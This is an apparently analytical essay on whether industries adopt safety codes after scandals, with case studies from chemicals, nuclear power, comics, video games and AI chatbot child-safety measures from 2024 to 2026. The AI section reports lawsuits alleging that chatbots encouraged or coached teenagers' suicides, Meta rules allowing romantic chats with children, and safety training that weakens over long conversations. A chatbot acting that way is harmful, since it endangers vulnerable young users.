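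Douek's other main complaint is that cooperation can make companies look responsible without solving the problem. In 2008, after scandals over their conduct in China, Yahoo and Google helped found the Global Network Initiative, which audits companies' respect for privacy and free expression. Years later, Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance showed that the audits had missed how much data many members were collecting. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and founding member, resigned.

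Douek objects to collaborations that companies set up in a hurry during a crisis, leaving the promised outside oversight for later. She does not want companies to stop cooperating, and she accepts that terrorists and propagandists use several platforms at once, so a ban on one may only move them to another. A scandal can likewise push companies to adopt a safety norm together before anyone has worked out whether it is a good one.

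### How much the rules still differ

Platforms' rules still differed widely in mid-2023, despite the cascades, according to *Community Guidelines Make this the Best Party on the Internet* (Schaffner, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024). The paper studied the rules on copyright, harmful speech and misleading content at the 43 largest English-language platforms that host users' content. These included shops, newspapers and pornography sites as well as social media.

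All 43 platforms had some policy on each subject, but only 21 had policies that defined anywhere what they moderated. The rest relied on examples. Seventeen platforms had what Schaffner and colleagues considered a complete set of components, covering why and what the platform moderates, how it finds violations, what it does about them and how users can appeal.

The rules were most developed where the law was most specific. An American copyright law sets out how users can complain and how others can contest a removal, and three quarters of the text about appeals concerned copyright. Only 9 percent concerned harmful speech, even though it had caused far more scandals. Public anger gave platforms a reason to ban things, but it did less to give users a fair procedure when a platform made a mistake.

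The pornography sites allow a rough comparison between the effects of a company's own scandal and a rival's. In December 2020, a *New York Times* column about videos of child abuse on Pornhub led Visa and Mastercard to stop processing payments there, and Pornhub deleted millions of videos from unverified users. In the 2023 data, Pornhub was the only one of the five sites with a complete policy. Size does not explain this, since XVideos was more popular and its policy was incomplete. The comparison gives no sign that Pornhub's scandal brought its competitors up to the same standard, but it is only suggestive because we don't know how complete any of the five policies were beforehand.

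These findings describe the platforms' written rules at one moment, so they can't show whether the platforms had been growing more alike. Schaffner and colleagues also did not study how well the companies enforced their rules.

### Where banned groups go

When large platforms adopt the same rules, the people they ban have a reason to look for a platform that hasn't. Tamar Mitts, a political scientist at Columbia University, followed 114 militant and hate groups across 67 platforms for her 2025 book *Safe Havens for Hate*. According to Olaizola Rosenblat's review, *Whack-a-Mole No More* (2025), Mitts found that the groups look for a platform that tolerates their content and still has a large audience, rather than simply choosing the most permissive one.

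Extremist groups also divide their work between platforms. Mitts said in an interview with Wang (2025), *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem*, that they organise on smaller sites and keep posting milder material on Facebook, X or YouTube to reach new people. Small platforms can stay permissive because governments and campaigners mostly pressure the largest ones.

Mitts found that when several platforms converged on stricter rules, extremist organisations had more trouble keeping official accounts, though they turned to unofficial ones. But smaller platforms that did not adopt those rules received users who were angrier than before. Stabile reports Mitts's finding that people who moved to the lightly moderated site Gab after Twitter suspended them became significantly more likely to post hateful content. They also engaged more with posts from the Oath Keepers, an armed militia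 group.

*Digital Aftershocks* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) reports that violent Islamist groups, which face stricter moderation than domestic extremists, have moved to decentralised platforms, where no single company can remove them. Douek describes how Islamic State accounts had earlier moved from the messaging service Telegram to a platform called Riot, and then to the smaller TamTam when Riot also cracked down.

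Olaizola Rosenblat points to a weakness in Mitts's method, which measured how strict a platform was by counting the types of content its written rules prohibited. A company can publish a long list of prohibitions and enforce few of them. X under Elon Musk also complicates the theory because it offers extremists both a huge audience and fairly light moderation. Extremists have less need to move to a small platform if a large one relaxes its rules.

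A norm can succeed among the leading companies and still reduce harm by less than their figures suggest. In a hypothetical case, a large platform removes 1,000 extremist accounts and 400 of them reappear on a small one. The large platform can truthfully report 1,000 removals, but only 600 accounts have left the internet. The people behind the other 400 may also do more harm than before if they are now among people who share their anger.

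However, small platforms do not always remain refuges. VOX-Pol's *The 'Great Migration'* describes how extremists began moving from Telegram to TamTam in late 2022, when Telegram tightened moderation after an attack on a gay bar in Bratislava. TamTam was not a member of the GIFCT, but it soon removed more than a dozen channels linked to the Terrorgram Collective, a white supremacist network. Stabile suggests that close monitoring and public pressure may explain the removals, and calls for more study of such cases.

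## What industry codes written after disasters achieved

Social media companies each kept control of their own rules, even when several changed them in the same week. In some older industries, companies responded to a disaster by agreeing on one shared code, and a few industries paid inspectors to check that members obeyed it. These codes give better evidence on whether companies change their conduct, because researchers can count chemical releases, accidents and reactor shutdowns.

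Such codes usually come from industries with damaged reputations. Jennifer Nash, who has studied American trade associations, observes that environmental codes emerged in industries that citizens and government thought were unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984 a poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The leak killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people and injured many thousands more, and it remains the deadliest industrial accident on record. Americans already had a poor opinion of chemical companies, and it got worse. The share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, according to industry figures cited in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical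 companies.

Executives at other companies later named Bhopal as their reason for acting. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes a vice president of Dow Chemical who called it "the wake-up call" and said that even a company with the best record in the world would suffer if another company had an accident. If the test is a company's own record, this is good evidence that a rival's scandal led others to act, though executives may also find it easier to say they learned from a tragedy than to admit they feared a law. The trade association that wrote the code was founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation.

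The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989, nearly five years after the Bhopal gas leak. Its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, and all had to accept the code to stay in the association. The code had ten principles and six sets of rules, with more than 100 practices on matters such as emergency planning, worker safety and how customers handled products.

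The code listed practices for companies to follow but set no targets for results. Its section on pollution called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving a figure. King and Lenox point out that a company could therefore comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider checked these reports. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

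### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the yearly reports on toxic releases that American plants must send to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

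They then predicted each plant's releases from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. If similar plants typically release 100 weighted pounds a year, one that releases 130 is dirty for its kind, even when a larger plant in another branch releases 500. This adjustment matters because Responsible Care attracted big companies, which would look bad in a simple comparison of totals.

Companies that were dirtier, larger or better known were more likely to join. After 1990, members' plants improved more slowly than those of non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so the safest reading is that they found no benefit from membership. The industry's weighted releases fell by nearly half over the whole period, but non-members sped up their reductions after the code began, while members continued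 at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

They also suggest why a dirty company would want to join. They compare membership to a "smoke screen" because it makes companies look alike, and after an accident a member can say that it was following accepted practice. This symbolic adoption has a practical benefit for as long as outsiders can't tell which members are sincere.

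The comparison could mislead if companies joined because they were finding it unusually hard to cut pollution, since the code would then not have caused their slow progress afterwards. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on the plant they were studying.

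In a hypothetical example from an earlier draft of the study, officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because the company has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. By comparing plants like that one with similar plants outside the programme, the researchers could approximate an experiment.

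A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code written after the Bhopal disaster, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership set a plant back nearly four years.

The size of this effect is less certain than the lack of benefit. In the draft, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, most estimates showed no clear effect, and several showed a 7 to 9 percent increase in air pollution. The method could also mislead if companies moved dirty work between plants. If Dow had responded to New Jersey by shifting production to Louisiana, the researchers would have blamed the code for the extra pollution there. Still, neither version of the study found that Responsible Care had made the average member's plant cleaner.

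### Fewer accidents, and less damage to rivals

The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3 percent from an implied rate of about 4.3 without the code. When they instead matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, the estimated fall was only 0.66 per 100, or roughly 15 percent of that rate. The true figure could lie between these estimates or outside them, but both methods found fewer accidents under the code, and even the smaller estimate meant savings of $180 million a year.

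One plausible reason a code would reduce accidents but not pollution is that an explosion makes the news, while routine releases appear in a federal database that few people read. An explosion also hurts the company's own workers and wrecks its equipment. If so, members took most care over the failures that could turn into scandals, which is roughly what one would expect from a code written to restore an industry's reputation.

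Barnett and King used share prices to measure damage to reputation. They searched newspapers for accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and kept 92 that had killed or injured somebody and did not coincide with other news about the company. As in the study of celebrity scandals, they compared share prices with those expected from the movement of the overall market. They did this in the five days after each accident for 735 companies that had chemical operations.

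Companies that had an accident lost about 1 percent of their value on average. The table shows how other companies in the same branch of the industry fared, with the loss in dollars for an imaginary company worth $10 billion.

| Period | Average loss after a rival's accident | Loss for a $10 billion company |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 to Bhopal | About 0.3% | $30 million |
| Bhopal to the end of 1989 | About 1.1% | $110 million |
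| 1990 to 2000, with Responsible Care | Negligible | Close to nothing |

So Bhopal made each later accident more expensive for the whole industry, and the extra cost disappeared once the code existed. This is some of the best evidence that companies really do have a shared reputation to protect. (Barnett and King left Bhopal itself out of the calculation because it was so extreme.)

Accidents at member companies did less harm to other companies than before, and companies that had never joined benefited as much as members did. When another company had an accident, members were no better protected than non-members, so membership did not show investors which companies were safe.

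Barnett and King think the explanation is communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and improved its emergency centre, which told firefighters what they were dealing with. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his old fears, though he still expected accidents. People who already know a plant handles dangerous chemicals and have met those who run it may learn less from an accident, and so have less reason to turn against the whole industry.

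This account is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect because Barnett and King did not measure how much any company communicated. New federal rules on chemical accidents also arrived in the early 1990s, and investors may have worried less about regulation once it had happened, but that would not explain why the improvement was linked to accidents at member companies. Fading memories of Bhopal do not explain the improvement well either, because the time since the disaster added nothing significant to their results.

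Together, the share prices and the pollution studies suggest that a code can restore an industry's reputation without making its members cleaner. The accident study, though, indicates that the effects went beyond public relations. But if tours and advertisements remove the damage a careless company does to others, those companies lose much of their reason to press it to improve.

The code later became stricter. Barnett and King report that new leaders disciplined some members, partly because published studies had suggested that the programme wasn't reducing pollution. From 2005, every participant needed certification by an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King says in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with contributing directly to the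 reform. That research was possible only because the law already required chemical companies to publish data on the pollution they released.

### The nuclear operators' institute

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died, but the accident became a national scandal. By December the American utilities that ran reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

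Adoption took about nine months, compared with nearly five years in the chemical industry, and the utilities had more at stake. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, after a remark by the institute's founding chairman, who had realised that an event at any American nuclear plant would affect all the others. This was partly because of the Price-Anderson Act, which requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's insurance will pay. Devanney, a blogger who argues for nuclear power, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact".

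The institute works roughly as follows.

1. A team of experienced plant operators, some of them on loan from other utilities, visits each site about every two years. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* gives the workload in the years around 2010 as 104 reactors at 66 sites.
2. The team writes a blunt report for the utility and the institute gives the plant a rating, neither of which the public sees.
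3. The chief executives of all the utilities meet to discuss the results, and they have to attend. An executive whose plant has done badly faces a room full of people whose business it has put at risk.
4. Insurers take the institute's standards into account when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.
5. If a utility still doesn't improve, the institute can take its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut a reactor down.

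People who know the system disagree about which of these steps makes it effective. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the private reviews and the chief executives, and plays down federal authority, penalties and public embarrassment. Michael Morris, who then ran the power company AEP, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at his two reactors but was less sure about two of his coal-fired units.

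Rees put more weight on the regulator, which he called the "gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that by 2000, after about twenty years, the institute had passed its own assessment to the NRC only twice, and that in one case the agency ordered a shutdown. Although referrals were rare, executives probably took their colleagues' criticism seriously because they all knew it could lead to one.

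Utilities will tell inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations less if they expect the worst findings to appear in a newspaper, so keeping the findings secret encourages candour. The Frontier Model Forum similarly fears that compulsory reports would discourage AI companies from sharing near misses. But secrecy also prevents the public from checking how strict the institute is. In 1990 two members of Congress asked GAO, the congressional watchdog, to review the institute's relationship with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (GAO, 1991).

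The nuclear institute's results look good. The United States has had no nuclear accident like Three Mile Island since. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes a 1998 MIT study that credited the nuclear institute's work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Utilities profit directly from these improvements, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Chemical companies rarely saved as much by cutting routine pollution.

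It is hard to prove that the institute caused the improvement, because the NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note another difficulty: when nearly every company in an industry joins a programme at the same time, researchers struggle to evaluate it because almost no non-members are left for comparison. The institute and the NRC also failed for years to catch acid damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor.

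Conditions in the industry helped as well. King and Lenox point out that it had few companies and that regulation limited competition between them. A utility didn't lose customers by teaching another how to avoid shutdowns. There were more chemical companies, and they competed with each other, as AI companies do.

The arrangement now faces a harder test. Nine companies, many of them started by technology entrepreneurs, are taking part in a federal pilot programme for new kinds of reactor. When Camacho wrote in April 2026, only one of them, Natura Resources, belonged to the institute's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC settled its rules for very small reactors.

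These newcomers share the risk of a ruined reputation but have had less time to see the benefits, and most have never built a reactor. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, which its chairman has justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If Rees was right that this culture depended partly on the regulator, relying on it to justify fewer inspections is risky.

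Oil companies have been slower to copy the model. After the explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers in 2010, the presidential Oil Spill Commission asked whether they could improve their safety culture as the nuclear utilities had. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the commission insisted that any industry safety body must supplement government oversight, because the industry would not reduce its risks enough without it.

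BP's history shows why the commission was wary of promises. After three serious accidents at a BP complex in Scotland in 2000, the chief executive told staff the company would learn from them. Five years later an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and investigators found that BP had not made the necessary changes. Yet in its review for 2009, BP reported that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. The company had concentrated on slips and sprains, which are easy to count, and neglected the equipment that could cause a disaster. An industry code can fail in the same way if it measures the wrong thing.

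### Comic books in 1954

American comic books were a mass medium for children in the early 1950s, and some of the most popular were about murder and the walking dead. In April 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which blamed comics for juvenile delinquency. A Senate subcommittee opened hearings on the subject that month.

William Gaines suffered more than any other publisher. His company, EC Comics, specialised in horror. A senator held up one of his covers, which showed a man with an axe and a woman's severed head, and asked if he thought it was in good taste. Gaines said it was, for a horror comic, and newspapers across the country reported the exchange.

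Gaines's competitors faced possible state and local laws, angry parents, and shopkeepers who might stop selling comics of any kind. The threat of a federal law was weaker than it seemed, since in 1948 the Supreme Court had struck down a New York law against magazines full of crime and bloodshed. The publishers didn't wait to see whether these threats would materialize. They formed an association in September and adopted the Comics Code in October, six months after he testified.

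The Comics Code of 1954 barred publishers from using the words "horror" or "terror" in a title, showing vampires or zombies, or portraying police officers and judges in a way that created disrespect for authority. Good had to defeat evil every time. A reviewer read each comic before it went to the printer, and only approved comics could carry the trade association's seal.

Most publishers followed the new comics code because of its seal. They had ignored the industry's 1948 code without consequence, but this time many wholesalers refused to handle a comic without the seal, so a publisher that defied the code couldn't reach the shops. Dell, the largest publisher, could stay out because its Disney comics were well known to be harmless.

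The code drove horror comics off newsstands within months. But it probably did nothing about delinquency, as there was never good evidence that comics caused it. In 2012 the library scholar Carol Tilley compared Wertham's notes with his book and showed that he had altered and exaggerated what his young patients told him.

The Comics Code also did damage. Competitors banned the word "horror" from titles, which hurt Gaines more than it hurt them because EC's best-sellers included *The Vault of Horror*. By his account, a reviewer later objected to an anti-racist science fiction story because its hero, an astronaut, was Black. Gaines printed it anyway, then gave up comic books and focused on *Mad*, which didn't need the code's seal because it was a magazine. The rules lasted with few changes until 1971, and the last publishers didn't drop the seal until 2011.

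### Video games in 1994

The next panic of this kind produced a more modest code. In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing on violent video games. They focused on *Mortal Kombat*, in which a winning fighter could tear out an opponent's spine, and *Night Trap*, in which attackers hunted young women through a house.

Nintendo and Sega, the two leading console makers, sold different versions of *Mortal Kombat*. Nintendo had insisted on removing the blood and Sega had not, and Sega's version sold better. At the hearing, Nintendo's representative attacked Sega and said that *Night Trap* would never appear on a Nintendo machine. Like Lyft in 2017, Nintendo was using a rival's scandal to promote itself as different.

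Nintendo still had to cooperate. In February 1994 Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal commission on game ratings, but made clear he would not press it if the companies produced a credible system themselves. They set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board that September, nine months after the first hearing, pre-empting the law.

The Entertainment Software Rating Board rates games by age but doesn't restrict what publishers can make. A publisher submits footage of the most extreme content, and raters with no ties to the industry choose the label. Console makers won't license an unrated game, and most large shops won't stock one. The labels allowed for more violence in games. Nintendo let the next *Mortal Kombat* game keep its blood in the same month that the board opened.

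Whether violent games make children more aggressive was disputed in 1994 and still is. The board addressed the narrower problem that parents couldn't tell what they were buying, and in time it helped keep adult games away from children. The Federal Trade Commission sent unaccompanied teenagers into shops to try to buy games rated for people 17 and over. They succeeded in 85 percent of attempts in 2000 and 13 percent in 2013.

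That improvement came years after the scandal, while a federal agency was checking the shops and publishing the results. The board also showed that it could punish a leading company. In 2005, when players found a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, the board changed the game's rating to Adults Only, and the big chains took it off their shelves.

### When a promise changes conduct

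Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed American industrial plants in many industries covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. They asked which of the plants that had promised to police themselves went on to comply better with the law.

Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through, which suggests that a code is less likely to reform the worst companies.

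This fits Responsible Care, which attracted the more polluting companies and had nobody checking on them. The finding about threats is harder to reconcile with the comics and game publishers, who acted under open pressure from senators and yet did change. The difference may be that their codes depended little on good faith. Shopkeepers could easily check a comic for a seal, while a chemical company's customers had no way to tell whether it had reviewed its valves. A threat may be enough to produce a code, but where conduct is hard to see, somebody has to keep inspecting after the threat has passed.

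The strong codes also gave an outsider, such as a wholesaler, a shop, an insurer or the NRC, the power to shut a company out of business. Responsible Care had no equivalent. Large chemical companies could have refused to deal with careless suppliers, but Barnett and King found only a few anecdotes of this. King lists outside coercion, impartial checks and a forum where members can revise the rules among the features that effective programmes share. The Comics Code shows that enforcement doesn't guarantee good rules, because the publishers enforced theirs better than the chemical companies did, although they had less reason to.

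| | Responsible Care before outside certification | Nuclear operators' institute | Comics Code | Video game ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry conditions** | Accept the code; no minimum safety record | Voluntary by law, but every utility with a nuclear plant belongs | Submit every comic for approval | Submit every game for a rating |
| **Inspection** | Companies graded themselves | Visits about every two years by experienced operators | A reviewer read each comic before printing | Independent raters judged footage from the publisher |
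| **Penalties** | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | Criticism from other chief executives, trouble with insurers, referral to the regulator | No seal, so many wholesalers refused the comic | A stricter rating and loss of shelf space |
| **Regulator in reserve** | Yes, but with no role in enforcing the code | Yes, with power to shut a reactor | Only the threat of new laws, of doubtful legality | A bill for a federal commission, later test purchases by a federal agency |
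| **Could one member's failure close down all?** | Unlikely; a typical accident cost rivals about 1% of their value at worst | Yes, or so the members believed | Possibly, if shops had stopped selling comics | Unlikely; the main danger was federal control of ratings |
| **What changed** | Fewer accidents, no fall in pollution due to the code | Fewer shutdowns and no repeat of Three Mile Island, though the cause is hard to prove | Horror comics disappeared, with no known effect on delinquency | Parents got labels, and shops eventually sold far fewer adult games to children |

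## How AI companies reacted to scandals over young users and sexual images

When parents began suing AI companies over the deaths of their children, the industry had no safety code enforced by inspections for chatbots that teenagers use. Each company chose its own protections and when to announce them, so we can compare the announcement dates with the dates of the scandals. The same comparison works for a second scandal, in early 2026, when people used Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent.

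### Lawsuits and protections, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. According to TIME, she alleged that one of the characters had encouraged him to end his life. Two Texas families also sued the company, accusing it of psychologically abusing children aged 11 and 17 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

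On 14 August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta rulebook that allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Twelve days later the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his suicide (AP, *OpenAI and Meta say they're fixing AI chatbots*, 2025).

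The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, responded on 11 September with orders to seven companies: Google's parent Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, its owner Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Anthropic did not receive one. The agency asked how the companies tested their chatbots for harm to children, enforced age limits and made money from users' engagement. It issued the orders under its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose (FTC, 2025).

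California's Senate Bill 243 had been before the legislature since January 2025. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to publish a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, including referral to a crisis service. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue.

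| Date | Scandal or official action | Company's measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI restricts sexual dialogue with minors |
| 14 August 2025 | Reuters reveals Meta's chatbot rules | Meta has just deleted the passages on flirting with children |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls |
| 29 August 2025 | | Meta says it is training chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide with them |
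| 11 September 2025 | The FTC sends its orders | |
| 29 September 2025 | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | California enacts Senate Bill 243 | |
| 17 October 2025 | | Meta announces parental controls for its AI characters |
| 29 October 2025 | | Character.AI announces a ban on open-ended chat for under-18s from 25 November |
| December 2025 | | Anthropic says it will block accounts that seem to belong to minors |
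| January 2026 | A New Mexico trial of Meta approaches | Meta pauses teenagers' access to AI characters; OpenAI begins estimating users' ages |
| March 2026 | A family sues Google over a man's suicide | |
| April 2026 | | Google adds a one-touch link to crisis hotlines in Gemini |
| August 2026 | | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| October 2026 | Nine states sue OpenAI | |

### Most companies waited for a scandal of their own

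Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Google each acted within about a month of becoming the target of a scandal. Character.AI introduced its first restrictions on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after the Raine lawsuit, but eleven months after Garcia sued Character.AI. Google added its crisis link a month after it was sued, according to Tech Brew's *Google Gemini beefs up mental health support* (2026). That was more than seven months after the Raine lawsuit, when OpenAI had announced plans for one-click access to emergency services.

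Meta's rulebook is the strongest evidence against a rival-scandal effect. Of the large companies, Meta offered one of the products closest to Character.AI's, so by the exposure test it should have reacted early to Garcia's lawsuit. Yet more than nine months later its rules still permitted romantic talk with children, and Meta removed those passages only after Reuters asked about them. xAI doesn't seem to have been deterred either, since it launched Ani, a flirtatious animated companion, in July 2025.

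OpenAI's case is less clear than the 34 days suggest. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) says that OpenAI had begun building tools for families earlier that year. If so, the Raine lawsuit may have sped up an existing project. Character.AI's troubles could have helped start that project, but OpenAI did not say what prompted it. Google also had some protections before April 2026, since its *An update on our mental health work* describes "existing" ones that stop Gemini from acting as a companion to minors.

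Snap doesn't follow this pattern. It began letting parents switch off its chatbot, My AI, in January 2024, nine months before Garcia sued, so her lawsuit can't have been the reason. Snap had faced criticism of its own in 2023 over what My AI told users who said they were teenagers.

### Possible effects of a rival's scandal

Character.AI's ban is the best candidate for a reaction to a rival's scandal. In a Mashable interview on the day of the announcement, reproduced in Creative Collaboration's *Character.AI* (2025), chief executive Karandeep Anand referred to OpenAI's recent acknowledgement, after a teenager's suicide, that long conversations can become unpredictable. OpenAI had published that acknowledgement in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day of the Raine lawsuit. *Helping people when they need it most* explains that ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline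 at first, but that its safety training can weaken over many messages.

This technical information was useful to competitors, especially Character.AI, whose daily users spent an average of 70 to 80 minutes on its service. A weakness that appears in long conversations should matter more there than on a service people use for quick questions. The record and exposure tests therefore both point at least partly to a rival's scandal.

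But Anand had an obvious reason not to say that a lawsuit had exposed a fault in Character.AI's product, because several families were suing the company. He told TIME that the lawsuits had nothing to do with the timing and cited research by OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Futurism found that the company's post mentioned news reports and questions from regulators but none of the lawsuits. A competitor's trouble may have been a more comfortable explanation for the company to give.

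Meta's changes in late August may also have been partly a response to a rival's scandal. Reuters' report on Meta's rulebook dealt with romance, racism, false information and violent images. Reuters (2025) then reported that Meta was training its systems to avoid both flirting with minors and discussing self-harm and suicide with them. This second report came three days after the Raine lawsuit against OpenAI, but also one day after Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, published tests in which Meta's own chatbots had discussed self-harm with users posing as teenagers. The dates therefore don't show whether Meta was responding to the lawsuit or to the tests.

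Anthropic comes closest to being a company with no scandal of its own. It already restricted Claude to adults, and in December 2025 it planned to look for "subtle signs" that a user was a minor and block the account, according to heise online's *Youth protection*. In a post on conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic wrote that the stakes can be significant when chatbots lack appropriate safeguards, which may be a tactful reference to its competitors. The case is not a clean test of whether a company would act without a legal threat, because California's law was due to take effect two weeks later, and lawyers could argue over whether a general assistant such as Claude counts as a companion chatbot.

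### Inquiries, bills and the wish to bind competitors

Officials reacted so quickly that companies rarely had time to respond to a scandal before officials stepped in. Senator Hawley's office (2025) published a letter to Mark Zuckerberg one day after Reuters' report. OpenAI consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about its parental controls (OpenAI, *Introducing parental controls*, 2025). Both were then reviewing OpenAI's corporate restructuring plan, so the company had good reason to please them whatever the public thought.

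Outside observers discussed Meta's parental controls in different contexts. ETCentric's *Meta Bolsters Parental Controls for AI in Wake of FTC Inquiry* connects them with the FTC's orders of the previous month, while ConnectSafely's *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters* discusses them alongside deaths linked to other companies' chatbots. Meta's announcement, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), mentions neither the orders nor the deaths and says that Meta had listened to parents.

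Senate Bill 243 allows minors to use companion chatbots, so it can't fully explain Character.AI's ban. A stricter bill, the GUARD Act, might explain it. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced that bill the day before the announcement, and it would bar minors from AI companions throughout the United States. Anand supported it and told TIME it would be sad if young users moved to platforms that did not take the same responsibility. A company that has already given up its teenage users loses little from such a law and benefits a good deal if its competitors must do the same.

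Meta paused its AI characters for teenagers twelve weeks after Character.AI's announcement. The timing suggests imitation, but YPulse's *Meta is suspending teen’s access to AI characters* (2026) notes that Meta was due in court in New Mexico the following week over social media addiction, and that lawsuits against Character.AI were also drawing attention to chatbots. Meta said only that it was building a better version. It paused the characters in every country, whereas it had planned to introduce parental controls in four English-speaking countries first. The New Mexico case alone therefore doesn't fully explain the pause, although switching a product off everywhere is easier than building a new one.

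*A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that AI companies have been adopting remedies that social media companies introduced first, such as age checks and restricted versions for minors. This supports the view that practices spread by example, but the example was also a warning, since Meta had just agreed to an $18 billion settlement over its social media platforms.

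State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose argues that many of them copy ineffective ideas from social media, including age verification and blanket bans. *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026) reports that New York and California passed further laws on children and AI in October 2026. With so much legislation in prospect, the no-threat test can be applied to almost no cases, and a measure from late 2026 is weak evidence about the influence of any one scandal.

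Most of the companies now refer users in crisis to a hotline, and several estimate users' ages, but they disagree about whether teenagers should use chatbots. Anthropic excludes teenagers, Character.AI lets them make stories and videos but not chat freely, and OpenAI has built a separate version of ChatGPT for them.

### Whether the protections work

Character.AI's first measures seem to have worked poorly. After Garcia's lawsuit it added parental controls and content filters, but advocates who tested the service in spring 2025 with accounts registered to minors still recorded hundreds of harmful interactions, including sexual exploitation. The company acknowledged that some of the conversations broke its rules and said it had adjusted its filters. When the company announced the ban that autumn, Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called it a "good first step". But Jain objected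 that the ban left in place the design features that make users emotionally dependent, and that suddenly losing a companion could harm a child.

OpenAI's parental controls apply only to teenagers whose account is linked to a parent's. Either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation to link, and the other must accept it. The teenager can later unlink the accounts, but the parent is notified. If the system detects signs of self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the parents. OpenAI admits that people can get around the safeguards and that some alerts will be false alarms.

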